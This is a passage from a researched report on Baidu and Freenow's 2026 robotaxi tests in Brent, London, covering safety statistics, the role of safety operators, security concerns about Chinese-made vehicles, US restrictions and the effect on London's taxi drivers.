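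Uber also announced Baidu cars the same day, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026), but less is known about them. Electrek's *Baidu’s Apollo Go begins London robotaxi testing with Uber and Lyft* treats Uber's tests as a separate project but doesn't give the borough or the number of cars. London may therefore have more than 24 Baidu test cars, or Uber and Lyft may be sharing some of them.

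Little seems to have changed since. In September, The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) still described Baidu's tests as being at an early stage. By early December, neither company had announced an extension beyond Brent or a date for removing the safety operators, and there were no public reports of collisions involving the cars. A minor collision, such as a scraped wing mirror, would probably not make the news, so the lack of reports mostly rules out serious ones.

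Government regulators had not formally assessed any evidence from Brent by mid-October. Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, reported that Freenow and Baidu had not applied to the DVSA for a driverless permit, and nor had their two rivals.

### The demonstration of 22 October

On Thursday 22 October, Freenow and Baidu presented the RT6 to the press in London. At the event, Danny O'Gorman of Freenow rode in the car with the Reuters reporter Marissa Davison and compared it to a learner driver. Davison reported that, according to O'Gorman, the companies hoped to have cars without safety drivers in London in 2027 and were thinking of tens of vehicles over the next year or two, to test the market. Ten months earlier, Lyft's David Risher had talked about hundreds of vehicles, without giving a date.

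Besides the speed bumps and narrow streets he mentioned to Davison, O'Gorman named roadworks as a remaining challenge, according to UA.News. He also said it was difficult to follow the rules of the road in a city where other drivers often don't. A robotaxi that keeps strictly to 20 mph will have impatient drivers behind it, and some will overtake where they shouldn't. Freenow is discussing with TfL how the cars should follow traffic rules, Eastern Eye reported.

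The ride is weak evidence of how well the software drives. Freenow could choose the route and time of day, and a short trip would usually go well even in a mediocre car. A car that needed help once every 100 km on average would still have about a 90 per cent chance of completing a 10 km ride without help.

O'Gorman's comparison with a learner is also less reassuring than it sounds. A driving test of well under an hour works because a person who deals sensibly with a bus and a zebra crossing will almost certainly recognise a horse, a flooded road or a police officer directing traffic. Software that handles the bus and the crossing may still fail to recognise a horse, so it needs a much longer test.

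He also told Davison that most Londoners were enthusiastic. In March, Censuswide polled 3,001 people for Freenow, and 58 per cent said they would be likely to try a self-driving car. Wright cites a YouGov survey for the London Assembly's transport committee, in which 42 per cent opposed the introduction of robotaxis and 29 per cent supported it. People may well be curious to try one and still not want thousands in their city. When the tests began, Freenow's chief executive, Thomas Zimmermann, wrote on LinkedIn, "We're in this to earn the right to operate."

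### What the missing figures would tell an outsider

If Baidu and Freenow followed the Code of Practice and published regular reports on the tests, each figure would need some care.

Distance is the most basic measure because nobody can turn a count into a rate without it. Ten interventions would be alarming over 100 km but impressive over 100,000 km. But some kilometres are harder to drive than others. A car that circles the same wide suburban road before dawn covers distance quickly and meets hardly anyone. To be useful, the total would need a breakdown by road type, time of day and weather.

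The best measure of progress would be how often safety operators take over. If the cars went 50 km between interventions in August and 500 km in November, on similar streets, the software would clearly have improved. However, the figure also depends on the operators. Baidu could improve it immediately by telling them to wait a little longer before intervening, which would make the tests more dangerous. It could also improve the figure by moving the cars to easier streets. The figure may get worse if a company sensibly moves its cars to harder streets as they improve.

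A single total also combines very different events, as three rides in Wayve's London cars show. On the first ride that Uber and Wayve gave a British journalist, the rear doors of a parked van seemed to swing open as the car pulled away on a narrow side road. The car braked sharply, an alarm sounded and the safety driver took control, according to Eastern Eye's *Uber’s robotaxis cost the same as a normal ride*. Another car, carrying a CBS News reporter, got stuck in a narrow passage, according to *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026). A third car stopped in Whitehall behind a vehicle parked in the middle of the road, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue. The safety driver had to steer around it, according to UA.News' *Uber launches Britain’s first autonomous taxi service in London*, a summary of an Autocar article.

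Each of the three would count as one intervention, although the van doors could have hurt somebody and the other two cars were only in the way. In a driverless service, remote staff might have dealt with those two cars.

A count of collisions can also mislead, even though it looks like the most objective figure. When a car runs into the back of an RT6, the RT6 has done nothing wrong if it stopped for a pedestrian, but its software is partly to blame if it braked hard for a plastic bag. Both crashes look the same in the statistics, so an outsider would want a short description of each one. There will also be very few collisions, because the safety operators prevent most of them.

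Near misses and hard braking happen much more often than collisions, so counting them reveals a problem sooner. But the counts are also easier to manipulate, since each company decides how close a near miss has to be.

None of these figures would show how much the cars hold up other people. A car that waits at every junction until the road is empty will rarely hit anything, but it can delay the traffic behind it. The London Assembly committee heard evidence of hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres that put people at risk. To judge the delays, TfL would need to know how often and for how long the cars stood still when they could have gone.

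### How far 24 cars would have to drive

Even complete figures from Brent would prove little about serious crashes, because those are rare and the fleet is small. The calculation is short.

If a fleet has crashes of a certain kind at an average rate of *r* per kilometre, and the crashes are independent of one another, the probability that it drives *n* kilometres without one is e^(−*rn*). This is about 5 per cent when *rn* equals 3. A fleet that has driven *n* kilometres without such a crash could still have a true rate above 3/*n*, but its chance of avoiding a crash over that distance would then have been less than one in 20. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate.

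To show that it is no worse than human drivers, the fleet has to drive until this limit falls to the human rate. Britain has had about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles in recent years, or 3.1 per billion km, according to the Department for Transport's casualty statistics. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 970 million km. If each of the 24 cars drives 150 km a day, the fleet covers 3,600 km a day and would need more than 700 years without a death to reach that distance.

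Injury collisions are far more common. Police in Britain record roughly 100,000 a year over about 330 billion vehicle miles, or around 300 per billion miles. The fleet would have to drive 16 million km without one, which would take about 12 years. For minor bumps, the last row of the table assumes an invented human rate of one per 100,000 km.

| Event | Human rate | Distance needed without an event | Time for 24 cars |
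|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 5 per billion miles | 970 million km | more than 700 years |
| Injury collision | 300 per billion miles | 16 million km | about 12 years |
| Minor bump | 1 per 100,000 km (invented) | 300,000 km | about 12 weeks |

At this pace, the fleet could have driven at most about 470,000 km from 28 July to 5 December, assuming all 24 cars were there from the first day. If nobody was injured, the upper limit on the rate of injury collisions would be about 6.4 per million km, which is 34 times the British average. Having no injuries so far would therefore be compatible with the car being either much more dangerous or much safer than a human driver.

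The national average is an imperfect comparison for Brent because it includes motorways, which have far fewer injury collisions per mile than busy city streets. If human drivers on the streets where the RT6 is being tested had four times as many injury collisions per mile as the national average, the fleet would need only three years. The assumption of 150 km a day, however, makes the estimated time too short. At 20 km/h, a realistic average in city traffic, every car would have to drive for seven and a half hours every day of the year.

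Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving the 16 million km without an injury collision. After one such collision, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so to pass the test the fleet would have to reach 25 million km in total without a second, which would take about 19 years from the start.

More cars would help, but O'Gorman's tens of vehicles won't be enough. Even a fleet of 100 would need almost three years for injury collisions and more than 170 years for deaths. The calculation also assumes that the software doesn't change. If Baidu updates it once a month, the 24 cars drive only about 108,000 km with each version. Engineers can reasonably assume that a small update leaves most of the car's behaviour unchanged, but they would be basing that on the software rather than on crash statistics.

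The formula also assumes that crashes are independent, but a fault in shared software or at the company's end can affect a whole fleet at once, as it did in Wuhan. Years of driving without a crash would be weak evidence of how likely such a fault is.

### What the safety operator hides

An operator is ready to correct the RT6 as it drives in Brent, so the collision record reflects how the car and the operator perform together. The calculation so far does not account for the operator.

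Suppose, with invented numbers, that once every 20,000 km the software makes a mistake that would injure somebody if the operator didn't step in, and that operators catch 98 per cent of these mistakes in time. The 24 cars would make such a mistake about every five or six days, but they would injure somebody only once per million km, or about every nine months. Somebody who looked only at injuries would see none for most of a year and might conclude that the cars were ready to run without operators, when they would then injure somebody about every five or six days.

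For this reason techUK's defence of the industry is weaker than it seems. The trade body told the transport committee that companies had tested self-driving cars in London since 2017 "without serious incident", and made the same point publicly in July. That record reflects well on the safety drivers and on how the companies run their tests, but it doesn't show how often the cars would have crashed without a safety driver. Without the distance driven, it doesn't give a rate of serious incidents for cars with safety drivers either.

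Interventions are a better guide to the software's mistakes, but counting them overstates how many it makes. A good operator takes over when a crash looks possible, before it's clear whether the car would have avoided it. After the incident with the van doors, Wayve said that the safety driver had made the decision and that it was confident its system would have coped. Wayve may be right, but nobody on the street could have checked, because the driver had already braked or steered differently.

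Engineers can check afterwards, to some extent, whether the operator needed to step in. They load the recording from just before the intervention into a simulator, such as Baidu's Apollo World, and let the software carry on driving. If the simulated car stops short of the van, they count the intervention as unnecessary; if it hits the door, they have found a fault. The result depends on what the simulated people do, though. It may change if the van's driver steps out, for example, and the engineers have to decide how likely that was.

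Companies that report only the interventions they consider necessary after replaying them in simulation will get a much lower number than companies that report all of them. Both numbers are useful if the reader knows which one it is. If Baidu and Freenow publish anything, the most informative report would include every intervention, the share that turned out to be necessary in simulation, and how the companies decided which were necessary.

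### Why a safety case needs more than road tests

No company can drive 970 million km in Brent before it opens a service, so a safety case has to combine several kinds of evidence with different strengths and weaknesses.

On a private track, a company can safely test how the car responds to a child in the road by pulling a child-sized dummy into its path a hundred times at slightly different speeds. It couldn't do this with a real child on a street in Wembley. These tests measure the braking distance of a real car. But a track has few streets and no real crowd, and the engineers only test the dangers they have thought of.

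A simulator offers far more variety than the tests in Brent but may be unrealistic. Records from other cities come from real driving and can cover hundreds of millions of kilometres, but the streets and people there are different from those in Brent.

Road tests in Brent can check the simulator's predictions. Suppose Baidu's simulated version of Brent predicts that an RT6 will have to brake hard once every 50 km. The fleet drives 3,600 km a day, so Baidu should see about 72 such events a day. If it sees 360, the simulated pedestrians or drivers are more cautious than real ones, and Baidu knows after one day that it can't trust the simulator's crash figures for Brent. If the numbers match for braking, gaps at junctions and how often people step into the road, the simulator's estimates for rarer events become more believable, though they still aren't proved.

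The tests can also answer many practical questions without much driving. Within a few weeks, the companies can find out whether the map is accurate, whether the car recognises British signs and how often it gets stuck behind a delivery van. Roadworks take longer to test because the car needs to encounter many different layouts. The operators can report which junctions cause trouble, and engineers can check whether the next version of the software does better there. The 24 cars are probably meant for this kind of testing, since the fleet is about the right size to find common faults but far too small to measure rare ones.

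### Whether a safety record transfers from another city

The best evidence that robotaxis can be safer than human drivers comes from Waymo in the United States. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) published a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers driving with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025, and compares Waymo's crashes with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

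Several of the objections to company statistics don't apply to this study. The cars had no safety operators who could have masked their mistakes, and the study compared them with human drivers in the same places instead of a national average. They drove about 91 million km, which is well over five times the distance the calculation above requires for injury collisions, but less than a tenth of what it requires for deaths at the British rate. Waymo employees wrote the study, which is a reason for caution, although outsiders can look up the crashes in federal data.

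In October the London Assembly's transport committee wrote that it remained "unconvinced" that such results would necessarily carry over to London's complex road network. It had heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there and who questioned the companies' safety claims. In June, the London Assembly's *How safe are Robocabs?* (2026) had summarised the sceptics' two objections, that the comparisons between cars with and without drivers are misleading and that too few miles have been driven. Kusano and colleagues have largely answered both objections for Waymo's injury crashes in America. The objection about mileage still applies to deaths, and to any company in London.

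The committee is right that the percentages can't simply be applied to Britain, partly because they compare Waymo with American drivers. The United States has about 12 road deaths per billion vehicle miles, more than twice the British rate. If human drivers in Britain also had injury crashes at somewhat less than half the American rate, a robotaxi with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than American drivers would have only about 57 per cent fewer than British drivers. This would still be a large improvement, provided the car drove as well in London as in Phoenix.

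A good safety record in another city might not carry over to London. Alex Kendall, the chief executive of Wayve, told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists, pedestrians and roadworks as San Francisco. His colleague Kaity Fischer had said 20 times for roadworks alone. These figures are rough, and Wayve benefits from making London sound hard, but nobody disputes that London has more of all three. A car that is very good at avoiding other cars at wide junctions but slightly less good with cyclists would have a better record in a city with few cyclists than in one with many, even with the same software.

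Self-driving cars can also have a good average record but perform poorly in particular conditions. Researchers at the University of Central Florida found that self-driving vehicles had accidents five times as often as human drivers at dawn and dusk and twice as often in turns, according to UA.News' summary of the Autocar article. In December, dusk in London falls at about 4 pm, when children are walking home from school. A record collected mostly in daylight would provide little evidence of how the cars perform at that hour.

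Waymo's trouble with roadworks is a recent example. Waymo claims on its website that its cars have 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, LBC reported in November. According to the same article, Waymo recalled 3,900 cars in June 2026 because a software fault could lead them into closed construction zones on motorways. On 5 November three of its cars still drove into a construction zone, which led to the California ban. The ban doesn't contradict the claim, because construction zones make up a tiny part of all driving and barely affect the average. London has far more roadworks, though mostly on ordinary streets, where cars are slower.

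The incident also shows the flaw in the popular argument that robotaxis would prevent the 88 per cent of collisions in Great Britain that, according to techUK, involve human error. Software makes its own mistakes, including some that a sober person would hardly ever make, such as driving past a sign that closes the road.

The American results are still relevant to London, partly because they come from San Francisco's dense, hilly streets as well as Phoenix's wide suburban roads. A car that can see in every direction and never gets tired or drunk has those advantages in Brent too, so the benefit would probably not disappear completely. But its size could change a lot, and only driving in London will show by how much.

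A more basic difficulty for Baidu is that Waymo's safety record can't show that the RT6 is safe, because the RT6 has different sensors, software and remote staff. Baidu has a long driverless record of its own, but it publishes too little about its accidents for researchers to examine that record as they can Waymo's.

Hong Kong is the closest match for London among Baidu's other cities. Electrek reports that Baidu's cars had covered more than 240,000 km there by late July. The 24 cars in Brent could drive that distance in 67 days.

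By the rule above, 240,000 km is far too little to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Even with no injuries, the upper limit on the rate of injury collisions would be 67 times the British average. The Hong Kong authorities allowed driverless tests anyway, so they must have relied mainly on something other than accident statistics. After the first day, the Transport Department reported that the cars had yielded to pedestrians, obeyed traffic lights and coped with heavy rain. An inspector can observe such behaviour in a short time.

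British regulators will have to judge the RT6 in a similar way, but on much busier streets than Airport Island's. Baidu could help by publishing how often operators had to take over on each kind of road, both in Brent and in Hong Kong before July 2026. If the cars needed help ten times as often in Brent over the same distance, outsiders could directly measure how much harder London is for the RT6.

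## Data, remote control and the American ban: objections to Chinese robotaxis

Some British critics would object to the RT6 even if it drove perfectly, because a Chinese company makes the car and its software. They worry that the cars' recordings of London's streets could reach the Chinese state. They also worry that Baidu, or someone who had hacked its systems, could use a software update or a remote link to stop or misdirect the cars. Keeping every recording in Britain wouldn't remove this second risk, because a company could still halt the fleet from Beijing.

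MPs had already raised the data objection in 2021, when, Clarke reported, a cross-party group wanted the government to keep the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing out of Britain because Beijing could compel it to hand over data. A conventional taxi app like Didi's mainly records where its own customers go, while a robotaxi also films everybody it passes.

### What the cars record and how it could leave Britain

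The RT6 needs its cameras and lidars to drive, so it records pedestrians, number plates and buildings. The recordings would be useful to Chinese intelligence only if somebody kept them, people in China could access them, and they contained something hard to find elsewhere. Anyone can already look at the front of most London buildings online. Repeated recordings of the same place are more valuable because they show who comes and goes, and when. Syrytczyk, of the think tank the Institute for Driverless Transport, warns in *A thousand Chinese Robotaxis could lock down London* that a fleet could track particular people or take routes past important buildings. Two dozen cars in Brent would rarely record the same person twice, but thousands across London might record many of the same people every day.

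Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, is most concerned for people from Hong Kong and Tibet, Uyghurs and Chinese dissidents living in Britain. He was one of several politicians interviewed for *Who's Behind The Wheel Of Self-Driving Taxis?*, an article in The House, a magazine about Parliament. Alessandro Arduino of King's College London told the magazine that data on people's movements and a city's layout could also be used for forecasting and strategic analysis.

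The Chinese law that critics cite most often is the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The law would make it hard for Baidu to refuse a request for data, but it isn't evidence that anyone has made one. Baidu has denied links to the Chinese state and military, and Syrytczyk writes that there is no evidence of foul play by Apollo Go in Britain.

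A security check in Oslo in late 2025 provided the best evidence that such data can flow to China. It found that 300 electric buses made by the Chinese company Yutong were sending data to the manufacturer, which said it needed the data to optimise their performance. That isn't spying, but China's intelligence law applies to anyone who holds the data there.

Storing the data in Britain would help only if the companies also limited who could see them, because an engineer in Beijing who can log in to a London server can copy what is on it. Monitoring the cars' connections would catch large leaks more easily than small ones. If each of an RT6's 12 cameras produced 5 megabits a second after compression, together they would produce about 27 gigabytes an hour, which would be hard to send abroad unnoticed. A list of 10,000 number plates with times and places, at 50 bytes each, would take up only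 half a megabyte and could easily go unnoticed among ordinary maintenance data.

It would be safer not to keep the information at all. The car could blur faces and number plates before saving a recording, and delete footage of uneventful trips within days. Freenow could keep passengers' names and payment details to itself and give Baidu only the pick-up point and destination. Blurring faces would, however, hide whether a pedestrian was looking at the car, which engineers may want to see.

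### How somebody could stop or misdirect the cars

Someone with the right access could tell many cars to stop, take over a car through a remote-driving link, or send an update that changes how the whole fleet drives. An update could do the most damage because every car that installed it would behave the same way.

The Oslo buses are again the main example. According to Syrytczyk, the transport agency Ruter found a Romanian eSIM, a built-in mobile connection, through which the manufacturer, Yutong, could conceivably have cut the power. Nobody has shown that Yutong ever tried to. No such "kill switch" has so far been found on Britain's roughly 700 Yutong buses.

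The Wuhan failure showed that many Apollo Go cars can stop at once, but it did not show that anyone stopped them with hostile intent. Syrytczyk writes that the failure was described as a cybersecurity incident, but the police called it a system failure.

The 2017 law is less relevant here, because blocking London's roads isn't obviously intelligence work. The worry depends more on the Chinese state's general power over companies based in China. Beijing would also risk much more by stopping a thousand cars than by quietly collecting data, because everyone would notice and Baidu's business abroad would probably be over. Stopping them would therefore make sense only in a serious confrontation, which is the situation Sobel has in mind. Criminals have less reason to hold back, and the London Assembly's *Call for evidence* (2026) mentions attackers who might disable a vehicle until somebody pays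 a ransom. Arduino considers a kill switch less urgent than finding out whether the companies can keep their data safe from malicious actors.

Switzerland has gone further than Britain in limiting a supplier's control. PostAuto, a public transport operator, plans to start a service with Baidu's cars in 2027. Syrytczyk reports that PostAuto owns the cars and the data they collect, has full operational control, and may take the cars apart to look for kill switches. All remote operators must be based in Switzerland and hold a Swiss driving licence.

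These rules would make a hidden SIM or an abusive remote driver much less likely. They are weaker against malicious code, since an inspector who dismantles a car is unlikely to find a few harmful lines in its software, and even less likely to find harmful behavior trained into a neural network. It would help to install each update on a few cars several days before the rest. A second company could also hold a digital key required to install any update. Neither measure would catch code written to stay dormant until a certain date.

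Sobel suggests that AI devices should have a kill switch controlled by the government of the country where they operate. This could stop cars that were driving dangerously, but it would not help against an attacker who wanted the cars to stop, and it would give hackers another system to attack.

### What ministers and the companies have answered

Politicians from several parties have called for caution. The former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith told The House he would like the government to block any robotaxi pilot that uses Chinese technology. The Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse was among those who wanted the London pilot to wait until ministers could prove categorically that it posed no risk to national security or public safety.

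The London Assembly's transport committee questioned four experts about robotaxis on 9 June 2026. *The rise of Robotaxis in London* (London Assembly, 2026) lists them as Thomas Ableman, Jack Stilgoe, Glenn Lyons and Nick Reed. *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse* (Visavadia, 2026) reports that the experts raised the security implications of Chinese-made vehicles collecting data on London's streets, but doesn't specify which ones. Reed warned of a "massive asymmetry" between what the companies know about their technology and what regulators know. That makes it harder for officials to check a supplier's assurances.

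Ministers have mostly answered in general terms. When a member of the House of Lords asked in January whether the government had carried out safety checks on Lyft and Baidu, Hendy (2026), in *Driverless Vehicles*, replied that no permits had been issued because the scheme didn't exist yet. He called the companies' plans a vote of confidence in British regulation but didn't say whether the government had carried out any checks.

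Britain's security agencies haven't published an assessment either. When an MP asked what the National Cyber Security Centre had concluded about kill switches in Chinese-made cars and buses, Jarvis (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, gave no assessment and referred to the centre's general guidance and two United Nations regulations. His sentence about taking national security "extremely seriously" was almost identical to one in Lightwood (2025), *Buses*, four months earlier. The agencies may well have made an assessment and kept it secret. Asked whether the police and security services were avoiding vehicles with Chinese software, Jarvis (2026), in *Intelligence Services and Police*, said the government doesn't routinely discuss operational matters.

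Syrytczyk reports that the Ministry of Defence has no central policy on Chinese vehicles on its land, but that some military officials have forbidden staff to connect their phones to Chinese cars or discuss more sensitive matters in them.

Syrytczyk writes that Apollo Go has promised to store all "service data" in the United Kingdom. It is unclear whether that covers the camera and lidar recordings from the tests in Brent or only data from a later passenger service. Baidu and Freenow didn't mention data storage in the statements Fleetpoint quoted when the tests began. Baidu, Lyft and Freenow don't appear to have said publicly who can access the London data, whether that includes staff in China, or how long the companies keep it. Neither Baidu nor Lyft answered The House's request for comment. Uber, which also plans to use Baidu's cars, said it works only with partners that meet its own standards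 and comply with the law on safety, security and privacy.

It is also unclear who controls the software. If Lyft only washes, charges and dispatches the cars while Baidu can update them whenever it likes, having Lyft manage the fleet does little to ease fears of remote control. Syrytczyk points out that passengers may see only a familiar American brand.

### What British law checks, and what it leaves to ministers

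The Brent tests began without a prior national security check. None of the conditions for road tests in Connick's letter concern which country supplied the technology.

Data protection law applies to the tests because footage of recognisable people is personal data. China isn't on Britain's list of countries with adequate data protection, so a company that sends such footage there has to assess the risks and put safeguards in place, usually a contract with approved terms. Letting a separate company in China view the footage remotely counts as sending it. But a contract can't release a Chinese company from its duties under Chinese law, and data protection law doesn't cover a lidar map of the street outside a military building if there are no people in it.

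A driverless service would face the cyber security checks in the permit process. Under the Department for Transport's guidance, officials may ask for a diagram of the data flowing between the car and its remote operators. Companies must consider which employees can access sensitive video or audio, explain where staff work, and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The department expects stronger evidence from larger fleets and from operators with more control over their cars.

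These checks are mainly designed to stop outsiders and rogue employees. UN Regulation 155, for instance, requires a manufacturer to identify threats to its vehicles and respond to attacks. That helps if a criminal gang tries to break into Baidu's servers, but much less if Baidu's own management orders the update under pressure from Beijing, because the car would accept it as genuine.

The guidance's requirements for vehicles, operators and security do not make a supplier's nationality a reason for refusal. But the transport secretary has discretion over the exemption a driverless car needs, and can attach conditions to it. The transport secretary could therefore probably require Swiss-style rules for remote staff and data, or refuse the RT6 on security grounds, without a new law. TfL might also raise privacy when it decides whether to consent, because its policy on automated vehicles covers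 the privacy of both passengers and people outside the car.

The government has changed course late before, with the Chinese company Huawei. In 2020 it banned new Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks and ordered operators to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. Rejecting 24 test cars now would be far cheaper than replacing thousands after Londoners had come to rely on them. But the government has been trying to improve relations with China, and in early 2026 Keir Starmer became the first British prime minister to visit Beijing in eight years. Hobhouse thinks the robotaxi plans show that ministers put trade before security.

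### The American restrictions

The United States once allowed Chinese self-driving cars on its roads too. Fortune (2024) investigated the tests, including WeRide's in San Francisco, and found that Chinese companies' cars received no more oversight than those of American or European companies.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department adopted a rule restricting certain Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), including the software that connects a car to the outside world and the software that drives it. Like British critics, the department warned that access to these systems could expose drivers' data or let somebody manipulate the vehicles remotely. The software restrictions apply from model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions generally from model year 2030, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026).

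Congress is trying to put a broader ban into law, which would make it harder for a future president to undo. Senators Bernie Moreno, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the Connected Vehicle Security Act in April 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 22 July, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026). The vote was unanimous, but the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted substantial revisions before the bill became law, according to Li's *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (2026).

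The July version of the bill would have barred Mercedes-Benz, because it applied to any carmaker with 15 per cent Chinese ownership and Chinese investors hold just under 20 per cent of Mercedes. The version that senators and members of the House of Representatives agreed in early December sets the limit at 20 per cent until the end of 2029 and 15 per cent after that, with possible exemptions, according to Business Today's *US lawmakers move to block Chinese automakers from roads until 2042*. Mercedes now supports the bill.

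The bill agreed by US lawmakers would ban the import, manufacture and sale of vehicles primarily designed or made in China from 1 January 2027, according to National Herald's *US lawmakers agree on bill to ban China-linked vehicles from 2027* (2026). It also covers Russia, North Korea and Iran. Davison called the planned ban permanent in October, but the December version would run until at least 2042, and the Commerce Department could extend it. By 5 December neither chamber had passed the bill. The House of Representatives was due to vote the following week and would need a two-thirds majority to pass it, according to Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*.

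The American ban covers whole categories of vehicle and doesn't depend on an inspection of Baidu's car, so British critics can't treat it as proof that the RT6 is dangerous. Its supporters also want to protect American carmakers. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), the sponsors talk about Chinese subsidies and factory jobs at least as much as about data. Britain would have to assess the security risk itself.

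### Why Lyft can use the car in London

The American rules restrict what companies import, make and sell in the United States. An RT6 that Lyft buys in China and ships to London never enters the American market, so Lyft can run it in Brent but not in San Francisco. Uber's agreement with Baidu also excludes the United States.

Davison writes that the planned ban is pushing more companies towards Europe. This fits the timing of Baidu's deals with Uber and Lyft, which it signed about six months after the Commerce Department adopted its rule. But Baidu had won a licence in Hong Kong two months before the rule, and it hopes for higher fares abroad than in China, so the restrictions explain its choice of London less well than they explain why it isn't expanding in America.

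Lyft itself wants a Western partner in Hamburg partly because of worries about data security, but it has not publicly explained why those worries matter less in London.

### Whether every modern car poses the same risk

Defenders of Chinese robotaxis can reply that nearly all new cars have cameras, mobile connections and software that the manufacturer can update remotely, and that Britons carry phones made in China. This is a good argument against singling out robotaxis, because Chinese brands already sell connected cars to British drivers. Banning two dozen RT6s would do little for national security if the other Chinese cars stayed on the road.

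The comparison with phones is weaker. Syrytczyk points out that Apple controls the software and data on an iPhone, even one assembled in China. By the same reasoning, a Chinese-built car running Waymo's software would be less worrying than a British-built car running Baidu's.

Both risks are also greater with a driverless taxi than with a private car. A robotaxi may film the streets for many hours a day on routes that a company chooses, while a private car is parked for most of the day and goes where its owner decides. If a bad update makes a private car accelerate, its driver can at least try to brake, but a driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat. This difference will matter much more if Freenow removes the safety operators from its cars.

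Waymo could technically do everything that critics fear from Baidu. It films the streets, updates its cars remotely and is subject to the American government, which can demand its data. But China is a strategic rival of Britain, and its courts, where a company could challenge a government order, are less independent than American ones. That is a reason to demand stronger safeguards from Baidu, but controls on updates and on access to recordings would be useful for every robotaxi fleet in London.

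## What robotaxis may mean for London's taxi and private hire drivers

A driverless taxi from any country would not need the driver who now earns a living from the trip. London had 106,468 licensed private hire drivers and 16,676 licensed black cab drivers in 2024/25, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee. The total of about 123,000 suggests that the usual figure of 120,000 covers both trades, not private hire drivers alone. *Driverless technology has to serve the public interest* (2026), an opinion column in LabourList, uses the figure for both.

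### A shrinking taxi trade and a crowded private hire trade

The number of black cab drivers in London fell by 35 per cent in the 11 years from 2013/14, when there were 25,538. The number of private hire drivers rose by 62 per cent over the same period, from 65,656. Driver groups and unions blame the decline of the black cab on higher running costs, problems with the Knowledge and the growth of ride-hailing apps, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL set to face City Hall questions around new Uber autonomous trials*.

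Danny O'Gorman of Freenow also pointed to drivers' age, saying that two-thirds of black cab drivers were over 50 and approaching retirement, Eastern Eye reported. That would be about 11,000 people, but only some of them are close to retirement, since a driver of 51 may have 15 years of work left.

The private hire trade has too many drivers. Elly Baker, a Labour member of the London Assembly, warned of "extreme competition for fares" that leads drivers to work longer days, according to Highways News' *Urgent action demanded to save London's black cabs*. The licence figures don't show how much drivers earn or how many hours they work, so someone who drives 60 hours a week counts the same as someone who drives only on Saturday nights.

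Drivers also have to pay for a car before they earn anything, which makes their income sensitive to small changes in demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver takes £180 a day after the app's commission and spends £80 on the car, insurance and charging, leaving £100. If takings fall by 10 per cent, to £162, most of the costs stay the same, so the driver is left with about £82, or 18 per cent less.

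Private hire cars may soon cost drivers more. Transport for London's *TfL sets out ambition for all new private hire vehicles* (2026) proposes that nearly all newly licensed private hire cars be fully electric from July 2028, and that no private hire car stay licensed after it turns ten. More than 70 per cent of the cars can already run without exhaust emissions at least part of the time, but that includes hybrids, which could no longer be newly licensed. A driver who borrows to buy an electric car in 2028 would be repaying the loan in years when robotaxi fleets might grow.

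TaxiPoint reported that the London Assembly's transport committee has asked the government to restore the plug-in taxi grant to its original £7,500 and to exempt taxis from VAT.

### Freenow's promise and the depot jobs

Freenow says the RT6s will work alongside its licensed taxis and minicabs without replacing them. More cars in the app should mean shorter waits, according to TaxiPoint's *Freenow by Lyft and Baidu begin London testing of Apollo Go*. Thomas Zimmermann, Freenow's chief executive, said the technology should support professional drivers and persuade Londoners to use shared transport instead of their own cars. If that happened, some robotaxi trips would replace private car journeys rather than taxi or minicab fares.

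Freenow has a commercial reason to keep black cabs, since they are part of what it sells. It subsidises people studying for the Knowledge and recently extended the subsidy to all current students, according to TaxiPoint. Still, the prospect of robotaxis could discourage applicants long before there are enough of them to take much work from drivers. Learning the Knowledge takes years, and a 25-year-old considering it needs to know whether the job will still pay in 2045.

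For drivers who do lose work, Freenow points to jobs in servicing and remote operations at the depot it plans to open. A former minicab driver would probably be good at advising a car stuck behind a delivery van, but would need training to repair lidars. People who chose driving because they could stop to collect their children from school might not want to work shifts at a depot.

There can't be a depot job for every displaced driver, because much of the financial case for robotaxis is that they need less labour per trip. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 robotaxis did the work of 3,000 drivers. If one remote worker could look after 20 cars, the fleet would need 50 remote workers on duty at any time, or about 250 employees to cover the whole week. One mechanic or cleaner for every ten cars would bring the total to 350, or roughly one job for every nine drivers. Whatever the real staffing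 numbers, the company would save little by removing the drivers if the depot employed anything like 3,000 people.

The App Drivers' and Couriers' Union (ADCU) also expects many of the new jobs to be tied to data centres abroad, according to TaxiPoint's *PAUSE CALLED*. The cars have to be serviced locally, but remote assistance could in principle be done from another country. Freenow hasn't said how many people its depot would employ.

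### Protests and two kinds of scepticism

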